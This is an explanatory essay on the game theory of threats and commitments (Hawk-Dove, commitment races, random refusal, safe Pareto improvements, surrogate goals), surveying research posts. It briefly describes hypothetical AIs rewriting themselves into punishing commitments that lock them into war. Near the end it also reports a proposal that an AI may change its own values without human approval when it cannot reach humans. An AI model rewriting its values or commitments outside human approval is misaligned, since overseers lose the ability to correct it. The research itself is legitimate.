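Yudkowsky claims that a rational agent should do at least as well as a rock. This supports refusing threats, because a rock can't give in to them. But a rock that always plays Hawk is a HawkBot, so it does well only against players who yield.

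Whether it makes sense for a threatener to fight a Refuser anyway depends on how many other victims are watching. Fighting gets him −4, when sharing would have got him 2, so he gives up 6 points. Each victim who keeps yielding instead of becoming a Refuser gets him 4 points instead of 2, so the fight is worthwhile if it keeps more than three victims from changing. It might well be worthwhile for a threatener with thousands of victims. He then counts as part of x, the share of opponents a Refuser can't deter.

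Refusing a rock may still make sense if someone turned themselves into that rock to exploit you. A commenter on *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that the refusal is aimed at the earlier decision to become a rock, even though the player is now an actual rock. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human.) People might try to avoid refusal by hiding where their rocks came from. But if most rocks turned out to be former bargainers, players would suspect every rock and refuse them all, so hiding a rock's origin would no longer help.

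This argument works only if the person who became the rock anticipated your refusal, at least roughly, so it doesn't help against someone who never thought about players like you.

### Commitment races

If opponents adapt to your policy, you gain by committing to it before they commit to theirs. They have the same incentive, which leads to a *commitment race*, in which each player rushes to commit first and so commits with too little thought.

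In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo described the danger for agents that choose only by expected consequences, ignoring how the situation arose. He called them bullies because they threaten anyone who might give in, and cowards because they give in to believable threats. In Hawk-Dove, such an agent becomes HawkBot if it expects the other player to yield, and yields if it meets a HawkBot.

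Moving first in this sense means committing before you learn about the other player's commitment. If you learn about theirs first, you are the one who has to respond. This can happen even if you commit years before they do, because you might have predicted their commitment. Thinking for longer helps you avoid a stupid commitment, but it also makes you more likely to discover a commitment by the other player that you have to give in to.

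Each player therefore has a reason to commit while it still knows very little. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AIs think briefly about game theory, then rewrite themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, a rival formula that gives each player the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. When the two AIs meet many years later, they are locked into a war.

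The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions agree in the running example, where both give each player 2 points. But if player 2 can use at most 2 of the 4 points, the solutions differ. The Nash solution still gives 2 to each, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each player two thirds of their maximum, which is 8/3 for player 1 and 4/3 for player 2. Each player may insist on the solution that favours them and believe they are only resisting a bully, but their demands then total 4⅔ points when only 4 are available.

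Kokotajlo argues that even clever agents may not see this coming, because the race pushes them to commit before they have become clever in all the ways that matter. Soon after learning about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad that he had no way to hold himself to it.

### Learning makes you easier to exploit

Martín Soto argued in 2024 that the race comes from a more basic trade-off. If you learn what your opponent will do, you can give the best response and avoid a crash. But if your opponent knows that your move depends on theirs, they can choose their move to control yours, as HawkBots do with a Yielder.

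An agent can weaken its position by working out what its opponent will probably do from the opponent's incentives, just as it can by observing the opponent. An agent that understands this might commit to Hawk immediately, to avoid working out anything that would weaken its position. If both agents do this, they crash.

Learning everything and then deciding which facts to use does not escape the problem. If that decision depends on everything you have learned, the opponent can still influence you through it. If it depends on none of that, you have effectively made the decision in advance.

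Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent gains nothing by staying ignorant, unless another agent is willing to accept a loss to punish it for knowing something. In his view, such an agent can learn as much as it likes and still respond as its earlier self would have wanted. It doesn't need the evidential agent's blindfold, for example, because it can look at the opponent's move and still refuse to yield.

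Soto agreed that an updateless agent can learn safely in this sense, but said his argument was about which facts an agent lets its *actions* depend on. The agent has to decide this using the beliefs it started with. Agents with different starting beliefs will decide differently, and their policies may not be compatible.

In Hawk-Dove, agents can crash even when they have similar beliefs. Suppose two updateless agents each start out believing that 80% of opponents will adapt to their policy and the other 20% always play Hawk. By their estimate, the expected payoff of always playing Hawk is 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 4 = 2.4, while the expected payoff of being a Refuser is only 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. Both therefore choose to play Hawk whatever they see, and get −4. They would have shared if they had known they were copies, but each thought the other would probably adapt.

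DiGiovanni likewise points out that two updateless agents that refuse to let their moves depend on each other's demands end up playing an ordinary game of Chicken, in which both move at once. The more each expects the other to give way, the more reason it has to play Hawk.

More intelligence might not solve this. Soto compares it with Go, where a smarter program can beat a human more easily but not a copy of itself, because the copy is smarter too. Smarter agents may find better ways to coordinate, but also better ways to get a little more than their share. Soto doesn't claim that agents will usually crash, and he thinks they might find that most kinds of learning are safe. He also suggests that agents that rely entirely on their early beliefs may not last as long as agents that keep learning, though exploiters could take much of what the learners have in the meantime.

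### Causal agents can commit too

If a causal agent commits to refusing before its opponents predict what it will do, it gets 2 from them, the same as an updateless agent. It can also use programs like CliqueBot and FairBot, because reading another program's code causally affects what a program does next.

The two agents still differ when nobody could have known about the commitment. A causal agent that meets a HawkBot without having committed to anything will yield. An updateless agent will still refuse to yield if refusing looked best given its starting beliefs. DiGiovanni argues that competition favours agents that others treat well after observing them, but it doesn't obviously favour agents that also accept losses when no one could observe or predict them.

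The forum post *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* suggests that functional decision theory isn't really a rival to the causal and evidential theories, and proposes calling it "commitment theory". (LessWrong is the forum where much of this discussion has taken place.) This seems a helpful view of Hawk-Dove, where the theories mostly disagree about whether to keep a promise you would have wanted to make but never made.

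*Precommitments* (2026) argues for such promises with a puzzle by the philosopher Derek Parfit. You are stranded in a desert, and a driver who can always spot a lie offers to take you to the city for $1,000, payable on arrival. If you would refuse to pay once safe, he can tell, and he leaves you behind. A commenter objected that functional decision theory solves the puzzle without any commitment in the usual sense. The author replied that the theory succeeds because it makes agents better at committing.

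In Parfit's hitchhiker problem, being able to commit to paying helps both people, since the stranded hitchhiker survives and the driver gets $1,000. But the same ability also lets an agent carry out threats. In Hawk-Dove, a commitment to Hawk helps the player who makes it only by taking the prize from the other player.

This is also why DiGiovanni thinks clever agents could still end up fighting. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, both players would rather cooperate than defect together, so they mainly need a way to trust each other. In Hawk-Dove, the players disagree about which of the outcomes that avoid a crash is best. An agent that is fairly sure the other player will yield might still risk a crash, even though everyone can see afterwards that a crash was wasteful.

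### Open-minded updatelessness

The worst commitments in a race come from agents that haven't thought of some important possibility. *Open-minded updatelessness*, a post by Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and Sylvester Kollin, proposes a way for such agents to recover. It distinguishes being uncertain about a possibility from never having thought of it, as when a player discovers a rule halfway through a board game.

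A *closed-minded* updateless agent ignores the new possibility and keeps to its plan. An *open-minded* one asks what probability it should have given the possibility at the start. It then switches to the policy that would have been best under those corrected starting beliefs, among the policies that fit what it has already done. The agent is correcting the beliefs it used to choose its policy, which differs from ordinary learning, where it would simply conclude from seeing a Hawk that its opponent is undeterrable.

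The post's example of this is Alice, who hadn't thought of the crazy predictor that always plays Hawk. In its version of Chicken, she loses 10 in a crash and 1 if she alone swerves. Once she has thought of crazy predictors, she should swerve if she decides she should have given them a prior probability above 1/10. She therefore swerves if she gives normal and crazy predictors equal prior probability. She might instead consider what kinds of opponents evolution or some other process would tend to produce.

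In the running example, the threshold is higher. Always playing Hawk gets Alice 4 against a normal predictor and −4 against a crazy one, while giving way to Hawk gets her 0 against both. She should give way only if she thinks more than half of predictors are crazy.

Alice's open-mindedness lets a normal predictor exploit her by playing Hawk. The post proves that, in general, no policy can both be best by the corrected beliefs and rule out this kind of exploitation. It therefore describes a variant in which Alice corrects her beliefs except where doing so would let someone exploit her. In Chicken, she then always refuses to give way, even if crazy predictors turn out to be common. Macé and colleagues prefer the exploitable version. They point out that if Alice had known about crazy predictors from the start, she would have given way to Hawk anyway, and normal predictors would have taken advantage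 of that too.

An open-minded agent might still want to close its mind. Other agents may find a closed-minded policy easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment. The agent might also worry that further thought will leave it with beliefs it doesn't currently endorse. So the pressure to commit early remains, though an agent that stays open-minded can undo some of its early mistakes.

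### Refusing the same HawkBot every week

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* gives a different reason for not being completely updateless. Suppose Omega comes back every week and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. An updateless agent pays every time, for the sake of a world in which the coin landed heads. Many people who would pay in the first week would feel foolish paying in the hundredth.

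A Refuser has the same problem if it meets the same HawkBot every week. After enough crashes, it is obvious that refusing will never deter this HawkBot. If the Refuser never updates, it keeps losing 4 points a week because refusing looked good before the first meeting.

Strange possibilities in an agent's starting beliefs can cause trouble too. Demski imagines an agent that starts out 50% confident that it lives in a world of lizards, who reward anyone who would have turned down Omega's bet on Earth. The agent is actually on Earth, but it still turns down the bet for the sake of the lizards' reward. An agent needs to start with a wide range of possibilities to learn what the world is like, so some of them will probably be this odd.

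He suggests, without fully endorsing the idea, that an agent should take each fact into account only after a delay. It would remain updateless about recent observations, so it could still refuse to yield to a new HawkBot. After enough weeks, it would accept that a particular HawkBot wasn't going to change, and yield.

The delay gives HawkBots something to wait for. Suppose a Refuser gives in after n crashes and both players know it. An opponent that keeps playing Hawk loses 4 points in each of the first n rounds and gains 4 in every round after that, while sharing would get it 2 each time. Over N rounds, Hawk earns more if

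4(N − n) − 4n > 2N, or N > 4n.

If the agent gives in after five crashes, an opponent does better by becoming HawkBot in any contest of more than 20 rounds. A longer delay deters more opponents, but it also lowers the agent's payoff against HawkBots that will never change.

An agent that expects to update later also has a reason to rewrite itself so that it won't. Demski raises this objection and replies that nobody has proved that updateless agents wouldn't rewrite themselves too. They might be unsure which starting beliefs they ought to have, and want to keep learning about this.

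### Could a superintelligence easily avoid these races?

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally argued that neither player needs to rush to commit. You lose your advantage only when you learn what the other player has committed to, and you can decide when to look. So you can take as long as you like to choose your demand, commit to something moderate, and only then simulate the other player. If both players do this, neither can threaten the other into submission, because each has already committed by the time it sees the threat.

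The players might still demand slightly too much, so the post describes a commitment that limits their losses when they do. Suppose two players are dividing a pie and each demands 51%. Each leaves the other 49% and destroys anything above that. Each then destroys a further half a percentage point of the other's share for every point by which its own falls short of 51%. Each punishment triggers more punishment, but the process converges with both players at 47%. By the same arithmetic, two players who each demand d percent end up with 200 − 3d percent each. Demanding 55% leaves them with 35% each, and demanding two thirds leaves them with nothing. Players limited to Hawk and Dove can't use this method, because those moves don't allow moderate demands.

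The author gave the argument a 75% chance of working the day after publishing it. One worry, similar to Soto's point about thinking, was that a player might accidentally imagine its opponent too accurately. Three days later, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw.

In Hawk-Dove terms, the flaw is that a Refuser could add an exception to its policy and yield to any HawkBot that committed without knowing about the exception. This avoids some crashes, and it gives players who know about the exception no reason to commit, because it doesn't cover them. But if Refusers adopt it, a HawkBot that committed in ignorance does best, so players again have a reason to race to commit early. The author still thought that the pie method might stop small disagreements from turning into disasters, but no longer thought that the races were easy to avoid.

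*Precommitments* calls commitment races perhaps the most dangerous use of the power to commit, though it doesn't examine how hard they are to prevent. It focuses more on how well agents can read each other. The philosopher David Gauthier described people as "translucent", meaning others can guess their intentions better than chance but not with certainty. AI systems might become more transparent than people if researchers learn to read what goes on inside them. Greater transparency would help a Refuser, which needs opponents to predict it correctly more than 80% of the time. It would also help any player who wants to commit to Hawk first and be sure the other player has noticed.

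## Can a player resist a committed Hawk without a certain crash?

A Yielder gets nothing against HawkBots and gives opponents a reason to become HawkBots. A Refuser removes that reason, but loses 4 points against every HawkBot it fails to deter. Players can make this tradeoff less severe by refusing only some of the time, or by agreeing beforehand to make a crash less harmful.

### Refusing some of the time

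Suppose you play Hawk against HawkBot with probability q and otherwise yield. HawkBot then averages

4(1 − q) − 4q = 4 − 8q.

An opponent that shares with you gets 2, so it does worse by becoming HawkBot whenever q is above 1/4. In general, the threshold is V/(V + C).

If you refuse just over a quarter of the time, each HawkBot you meet costs you about 1 point on average instead of 4. Suppose a share x of your opponents are HawkBots whatever you do, and the rest predict your policy and share. You then average

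−x + 2(1 − x) = 2 − 3x,

which is better than the Yielder's 0 as long as x is below 2/3. Certain refusal is better than yielding only if x is below 1/3.

The gap widens as crashes get deadlier. With C at 400, each player loses 198 points in a crash, but refusing about 1% of the time is enough to deter an opponent. Random refusal then beats yielding as long as no more than half of your opponents stay HawkBots whatever you do, while certain refusal does worse than yielding if more than one in 100 do.

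The forum post *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them* considers a game of Chicken in which a fair agreement is worth 2 to each player, a Hawk gets 5 if the other player swerves, and a crash is worth -100. It recommends swerving 97% of the time against a driver who has committed to going straight. That driver then averages 1.85, slightly less than the fair 2.

The idea comes from a story by Yudkowsky in which children play the Ultimatum Game. One player proposes how to divide a sum, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. If someone offers you $4 out of $10 and keeps $6, you accept with probability slightly below 5/6, so that they average slightly less than $5. If they offer $1, you accept with probability slightly below 5/9. Rejecting every offer under $5 would deter low offers just as well, but you would get nothing from people who make them anyway.

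### Keeping to the odds

Random refusal works only if you follow the draw. When the draw is to refuse, you will face the same temptation to yield as a Refuser, but this will happen less often.

Deterrence also depends on how likely the opponent thinks you are to follow your policy of refusing to give way to a HawkBot with probability q. Suppose it thinks there is a probability s that you follow the policy, and that otherwise you would share with anyone who shares but always give way to a HawkBot. It then expects you to refuse with probability sq, so q has to be above 1/(4s). If s is 80%, you have to refuse more than 31% of the time, and if s is 50%, more than half the time. If s is below 25%, even certain refusal won't deter it.

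The same formula applies to an opponent that can't tell players apart, with s as the share of players who follow the policy.

A player's past behaviour is weak evidence of how often they refuse to yield. Someone who refuses a quarter of the time still has about a 32% chance of yielding to four HawkBots in a row. A program can show an opponent the code that makes the random draw, but a person can't. One commenter asked how anyone could announce this policy in real life without being accused of gambling with lives. Another suggested publishing statistics about past decisions.

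A refusal must also be final. If HawkBot can offer to share after you refuse, it gets 4 with probability 3/4 and 2 otherwise, an average of 3.5. The post's author describes the same weakness in the $10 game, where someone who asks for $9 and offers an even split if you reject it averages about $7. The author proposes explaining your policy first and allowing no further offers after a random rejection. A commenter replied that a strict rule would lose deals where someone has an honest reason to improve an offer, such as learning that the goods are worth more than they thought.

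How often you should refuse to give in depends on the opponent's payoffs. If a crash gave the opponent −1 instead of −4, you would have to refuse more than 40% of the time. The post advises never giving in when you know nothing about the other side's payoffs, but that makes the crash certain again. One commenter noted, as an exception, that refusing to pay won't deter a bank from repossessing a house after missed mortgage payments, because repossession is in the bank's own interest.

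### Disagreeing about the fair share

HawkBot demands the whole prize, but people often disagree by much less. Suppose the other player can demand any amount d, you think 2 each is fair, and a refusal causes a crash. If you refuse with probability r, they average d(1 − r) − 4r. This is less than 2 when

r > (d − 2)/(d + 4).

A demand for 2.4 therefore calls for a refusal rate just above 1/16.

| Their demand | Refusal rate needed to deter it | Your average if they demand it anyway | Your payoff if you always accept |
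|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 6.3% | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| 2.8 | 11.8% | 0.59 | 1.2 |
| 3.2 | 16.7% | 0 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 25% | −1 | 0 |

Small disagreements rarely end in a crash under this rule, and neither player has to accept the other's idea of fairness.

Each player might think they deserve 2.4. Each then considers 1.6 fair for the other, and has to refuse a demand for 2.4 slightly more than 1/8 of the time to make it unprofitable. Suppose each independently insists on 2.4 with probability 1/8 and otherwise accepts 1.6, and they split anything left over. They crash only when both insist, which happens in one game out of 64 on average, and each averages 1.91. But if both have irrevocably committed to 2.4, they always crash.

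Random refusal also makes mistaken identity less harmful. If two players who each refuse a quarter of the time mistake each other for HawkBot, they crash in one game out of 16 and get an average payoff of 1.63. Two Refusers who make the same mistake always crash.

### If the other player doesn't respond

Refusing to yield a quarter of the time lowers your average score by 1 point against a HawkBot that nothing could have deterred. The post still recommends treating a player whose behaviour is fixed (a "stone") like any other opponent, because people will then send fewer such players against you.

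A commenter objected that if a boulder rolls towards your car, you should obviously swerve. The post's author agreed about natural boulders, but not about boulders that someone sent because they expected you to swerve. If you can't tell which kind you face, randomly refusing to swerve loses you only 1 point on average when you are wrong, instead of 4.

A more serious problem, as in any commitment race, is that the threatener can ignore your odds just as you ignore their commitment. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* discusses a "Fair Policy" of making a fair demand and rejecting unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are. This policy would prevent conflict if nearly everyone adopted it, or if other players chose their best response to it. But you aren't choosing your best response to the threatener's policy, so you have little reason to be confident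 that they will choose their best response to yours.

The arithmetic of random refusal doesn't show that threateners would back down first. There may be other reasons to expect this, for instance that their possible victims could cooperate with each other, but that would need a separate argument.

### Why a cheaper crash can backfire

The players could try to make crashes less harmful instead of less frequent. Suppose airbags raise each player's payoff in a crash from −4 to −1. If both kept playing Hawk a third of the time, their average payoff would rise from 1.33 to 1.67.

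But they now have less reason to yield. Compared with Dove, playing Hawk still gains 2 against a Dove, but loses only 1 against a Hawk. The two moves pay the same when

2(1 − p) = p, which gives p = 2/3.

In the new mixed equilibrium, the players crash four times in nine instead of once in nine. The airbags make both players worse off, lowering the average payoff to 0.67.

| Payoff from a crash | How often each plays Hawk in the mixed equilibrium | Average payoff | Average payoff if they still played Hawk 1/3 of the time |
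|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1/3 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| −1 | 2/3 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| 0 | always | 0 | 1.78 |

Once a crash is no worse than yielding, nobody has a reason to yield. The players can get the gains in the last column only if they keep acting as though they would still lose 4 points in a crash.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Agreeing on one is hard in Chicken because the players may disagree about what would happen without it. A coin toss is worth 2 to each player, but a player who expects to win the whole prize will turn it down. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) adds that players might pretend to expect a win in order to get a better deal.

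A *safe Pareto improvement* avoids this disagreement because it leaves nobody worse off however the original game would have gone. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives the example of two countries that want the same oil-rich desert. Each parliament appoints a commission to decide whether to claim it. If both countries have armies ready, a country gets 2 for an unopposed claim, 0 for yielding and 1 if neither claims. If both claim, they go to war and each gets −3. These are the Hawk-Dove payoffs with V = 2 and C = 8.

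If both countries leave their armies at home, rival claims don't lead to war, and each gets 1. But a country without an army loses 5 to a country with one, so neither wants to disarm alone.

The parliaments can solve this by giving both commissions the same two instructions:

1. Leave the army at home.
2. Treat a clash between two unarmed claims as though it were worth −3.

The commissions face the same payoffs as before, so they should claim the desert in the same cases as before. Each country now gets 1 instead of −3 where there would have been a war, and every other result is unchanged. The parliaments don't need to know how likely war was. If the commissions play the mixed equilibrium, each claims the desert a quarter of the time, and each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1.

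Each parliament tells its commission to send the army and claim the desert if the other parliament gives different instructions. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that players can reach any safe Pareto improvement through a program equilibrium like this, as long as the original game would give each player at least what it could guarantee itself.

In the running example, the players could agree on a mock crash that actually gives each of them −1, and tell their delegates to treat it as −4. The delegates would still play Hawk a third of the time, and each player would average 1.67.

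This depends on two assumptions about the delegates. The first is that they never choose a move that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, and that removing such moves doesn't affect their other choices. The second is that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the moves and the scale of the payoffs. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) also relies on the second assumption.

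The assumption is reasonable for software that acts only on the payoffs in its instructions. But human delegates who know that the war is fake might become bolder, even if their pay depends on treating it as real.

### Selling the right to be paid after a crash

The two countries had a harmless substitute for war, but ordinary Hawk-Dove has only two moves, and neither is always worse than the other, so most earlier methods offer no safe Pareto improvement. Sauerberg and Oesterheld get around this by adding a third person, whom they call an outside bettor. Their example is a slightly different Chicken game, but the scheme also works in the running example if the players can transfer points to each other.

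You and the other player each secretly write down "Hawk" or "Dove". Whatever you write, you share the prize and get 2 each. You then make payments so that your payoffs match the original matrix. If only you wrote "Hawk", the other player pays you 2. If both of you wrote "Hawk", each pays 6 to the outside bettor, which leaves each of you with −4.

Before writing anything, the two of you sell the bettor the right to these payments. A bettor who expects you both to write "Hawk" one time in nine should be willing to pay up to 12/9, or 4/3. Each of you gets half, which raises your average from 4/3 to 2, and neither of you ever crashes.

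Players get the extra 2/3 whatever they write, so it doesn't make "Hawk" more attractive. Ordinary insurance would, because it pays out after a crash. Here the players receive money beforehand and pay after a "crash", so a "crash" is as bad for them as ever.

The players must not commit to Hawk before the sale, since that would make a payout more likely and so raise the price. The bettor must have no influence over what the players write, and the players shouldn't learn the price until afterwards, because it would reveal what the bettor expects. Both players must also be able to pay 6 points, so the scheme doesn't suit a game in which they are risking their lives.

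### Surrogate goals

A player might also be able to redirect a threat by changing what it cares about. Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, imagines that Bob threatens to kill Alice unless she gives him money. Alice changes her preferences so that she also cares strongly that no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across exists. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. If she refuses and he carries out that threat, the result is a useless sphere rather than Alice's death.

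The sphere is a *surrogate goal*. Alice should give in to threats about it as often as she used to give in to death threats, so she may still lose money. The surrogate goal is meant only to make carried-out threats harmless by her original standards.

Bob has to believe that Alice has really adopted the surrogate goal. After adopting it, she has a reason to keep it secret, because anyone who finds out can threaten her with spheres. Baumann therefore suggests announcing the change before making it. Convincing others might be easier for an AI system, which could have the surrogate goal from the start and let them check it.

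The new goal should also not change how attractive it is to threaten Alice. If spheres are easier to threaten than lives, she will face more threats. If they are harder to threaten, Bob may punish her for adopting the goal, and he would target her life to discourage the change. Bob could also threaten both her life and the spheres to frighten her as much as possible.

Yudkowsky objected that such an agent would want to change itself again. The new Alice really cares about platinum spheres, so she might adopt another surrogate goal to protect them, or remove this one so that nobody could exploit it. Baumann thinks she could prevent this by also valuing her new preferences. An updateless agent might not need to change its preferences, because it could follow a policy of responding to threats involving spheres as though it cared about them.

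### Would each player agree?

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, held a workshop on safe Pareto improvements in February 2026 and published a research agenda in April, according to its *Summer Update 2026*. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* focuses on whether each player would choose to take part. An arrangement that makes everyone better off for any given set of demands may still lead players to demand more.

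Suppose you expect the other player to play Hawk 10% of the time when crashes are real. Playing Hawk then earns you 3.2 on average. If you both agree to replace the real crash with a mock one worth −1, and the other player's behaviour doesn't change, your average rises to 3.5. But if the mock crash makes them play Hawk more than 16% of the time, you would do better with the real one.

To reassure you, the other player could promise *participation independence*, which means making the same demand whether or not you take part. A stricter condition, *foreknowledge independence*, also requires that demand to be the same as the one they would have made had they known beforehand that you wouldn't take part. Someone who demands 60% of the prize from everyone meets the first condition but fails the second if they would have demanded only 50% had they known you wouldn't take part. It is unclear whether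 the stricter condition is necessary, and both are hard to verify because they depend on what someone would have done in a situation that didn't happen.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies players who have beliefs about each other. Their programs play as they otherwise would, but if this leads to conflict, they propose outcomes that are better for both and accept one if their proposals match. Two Hawks could both propose 0 each instead of −4. If each proposes 3 for itself and 1 for the other, the proposals don't match, and the players are again bargaining over the prize.

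DiGiovanni reports that, under certain assumptions, players would each choose a version that gives both players at least what each would have got by conceding everything, which is 0 in Hawk-Dove. The assumptions include that players commit independently, can verify what each other's programs would have done, and don't expect those who opt out to bargain harder against those who take part. A follow-up post listed in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* also treats signalling aggressiveness as an obstacle to taking part.

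Oesterheld has also pointed out that even if a safe Pareto improvement is better than the default instructions, a player could still prefer a third option to both, such as telling its delegate always to play Hawk. Showing that the improvement is better than the default therefore doesn't show that anyone should choose it.

The order of decisions also matters. Suppose your opponent knows that it will really lose only 1 point in a crash, and that you refuse a quarter of the time. It would then get 4 − 5/4 = 2.75 by becoming HawkBot, more than the 2 from sharing, so your refusals would no longer deter it. Your refusals would still work if your opponent left the decision to a delegate that treated the mock crash as −4. This is one reason to adopt surrogate goals before making other commitments, as Oesterheld recommends.

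DiGiovanni worries that people or AI systems could rule out these arrangements by accident. For example, developers might forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any humans.

The agenda also includes testing whether current models recommend irreversible commitments that would prevent a safe Pareto improvement later. DiGiovanni's impression is that the models mostly reason poorly about the subject, even with a lot of background material, though they can help with some parts of the research.
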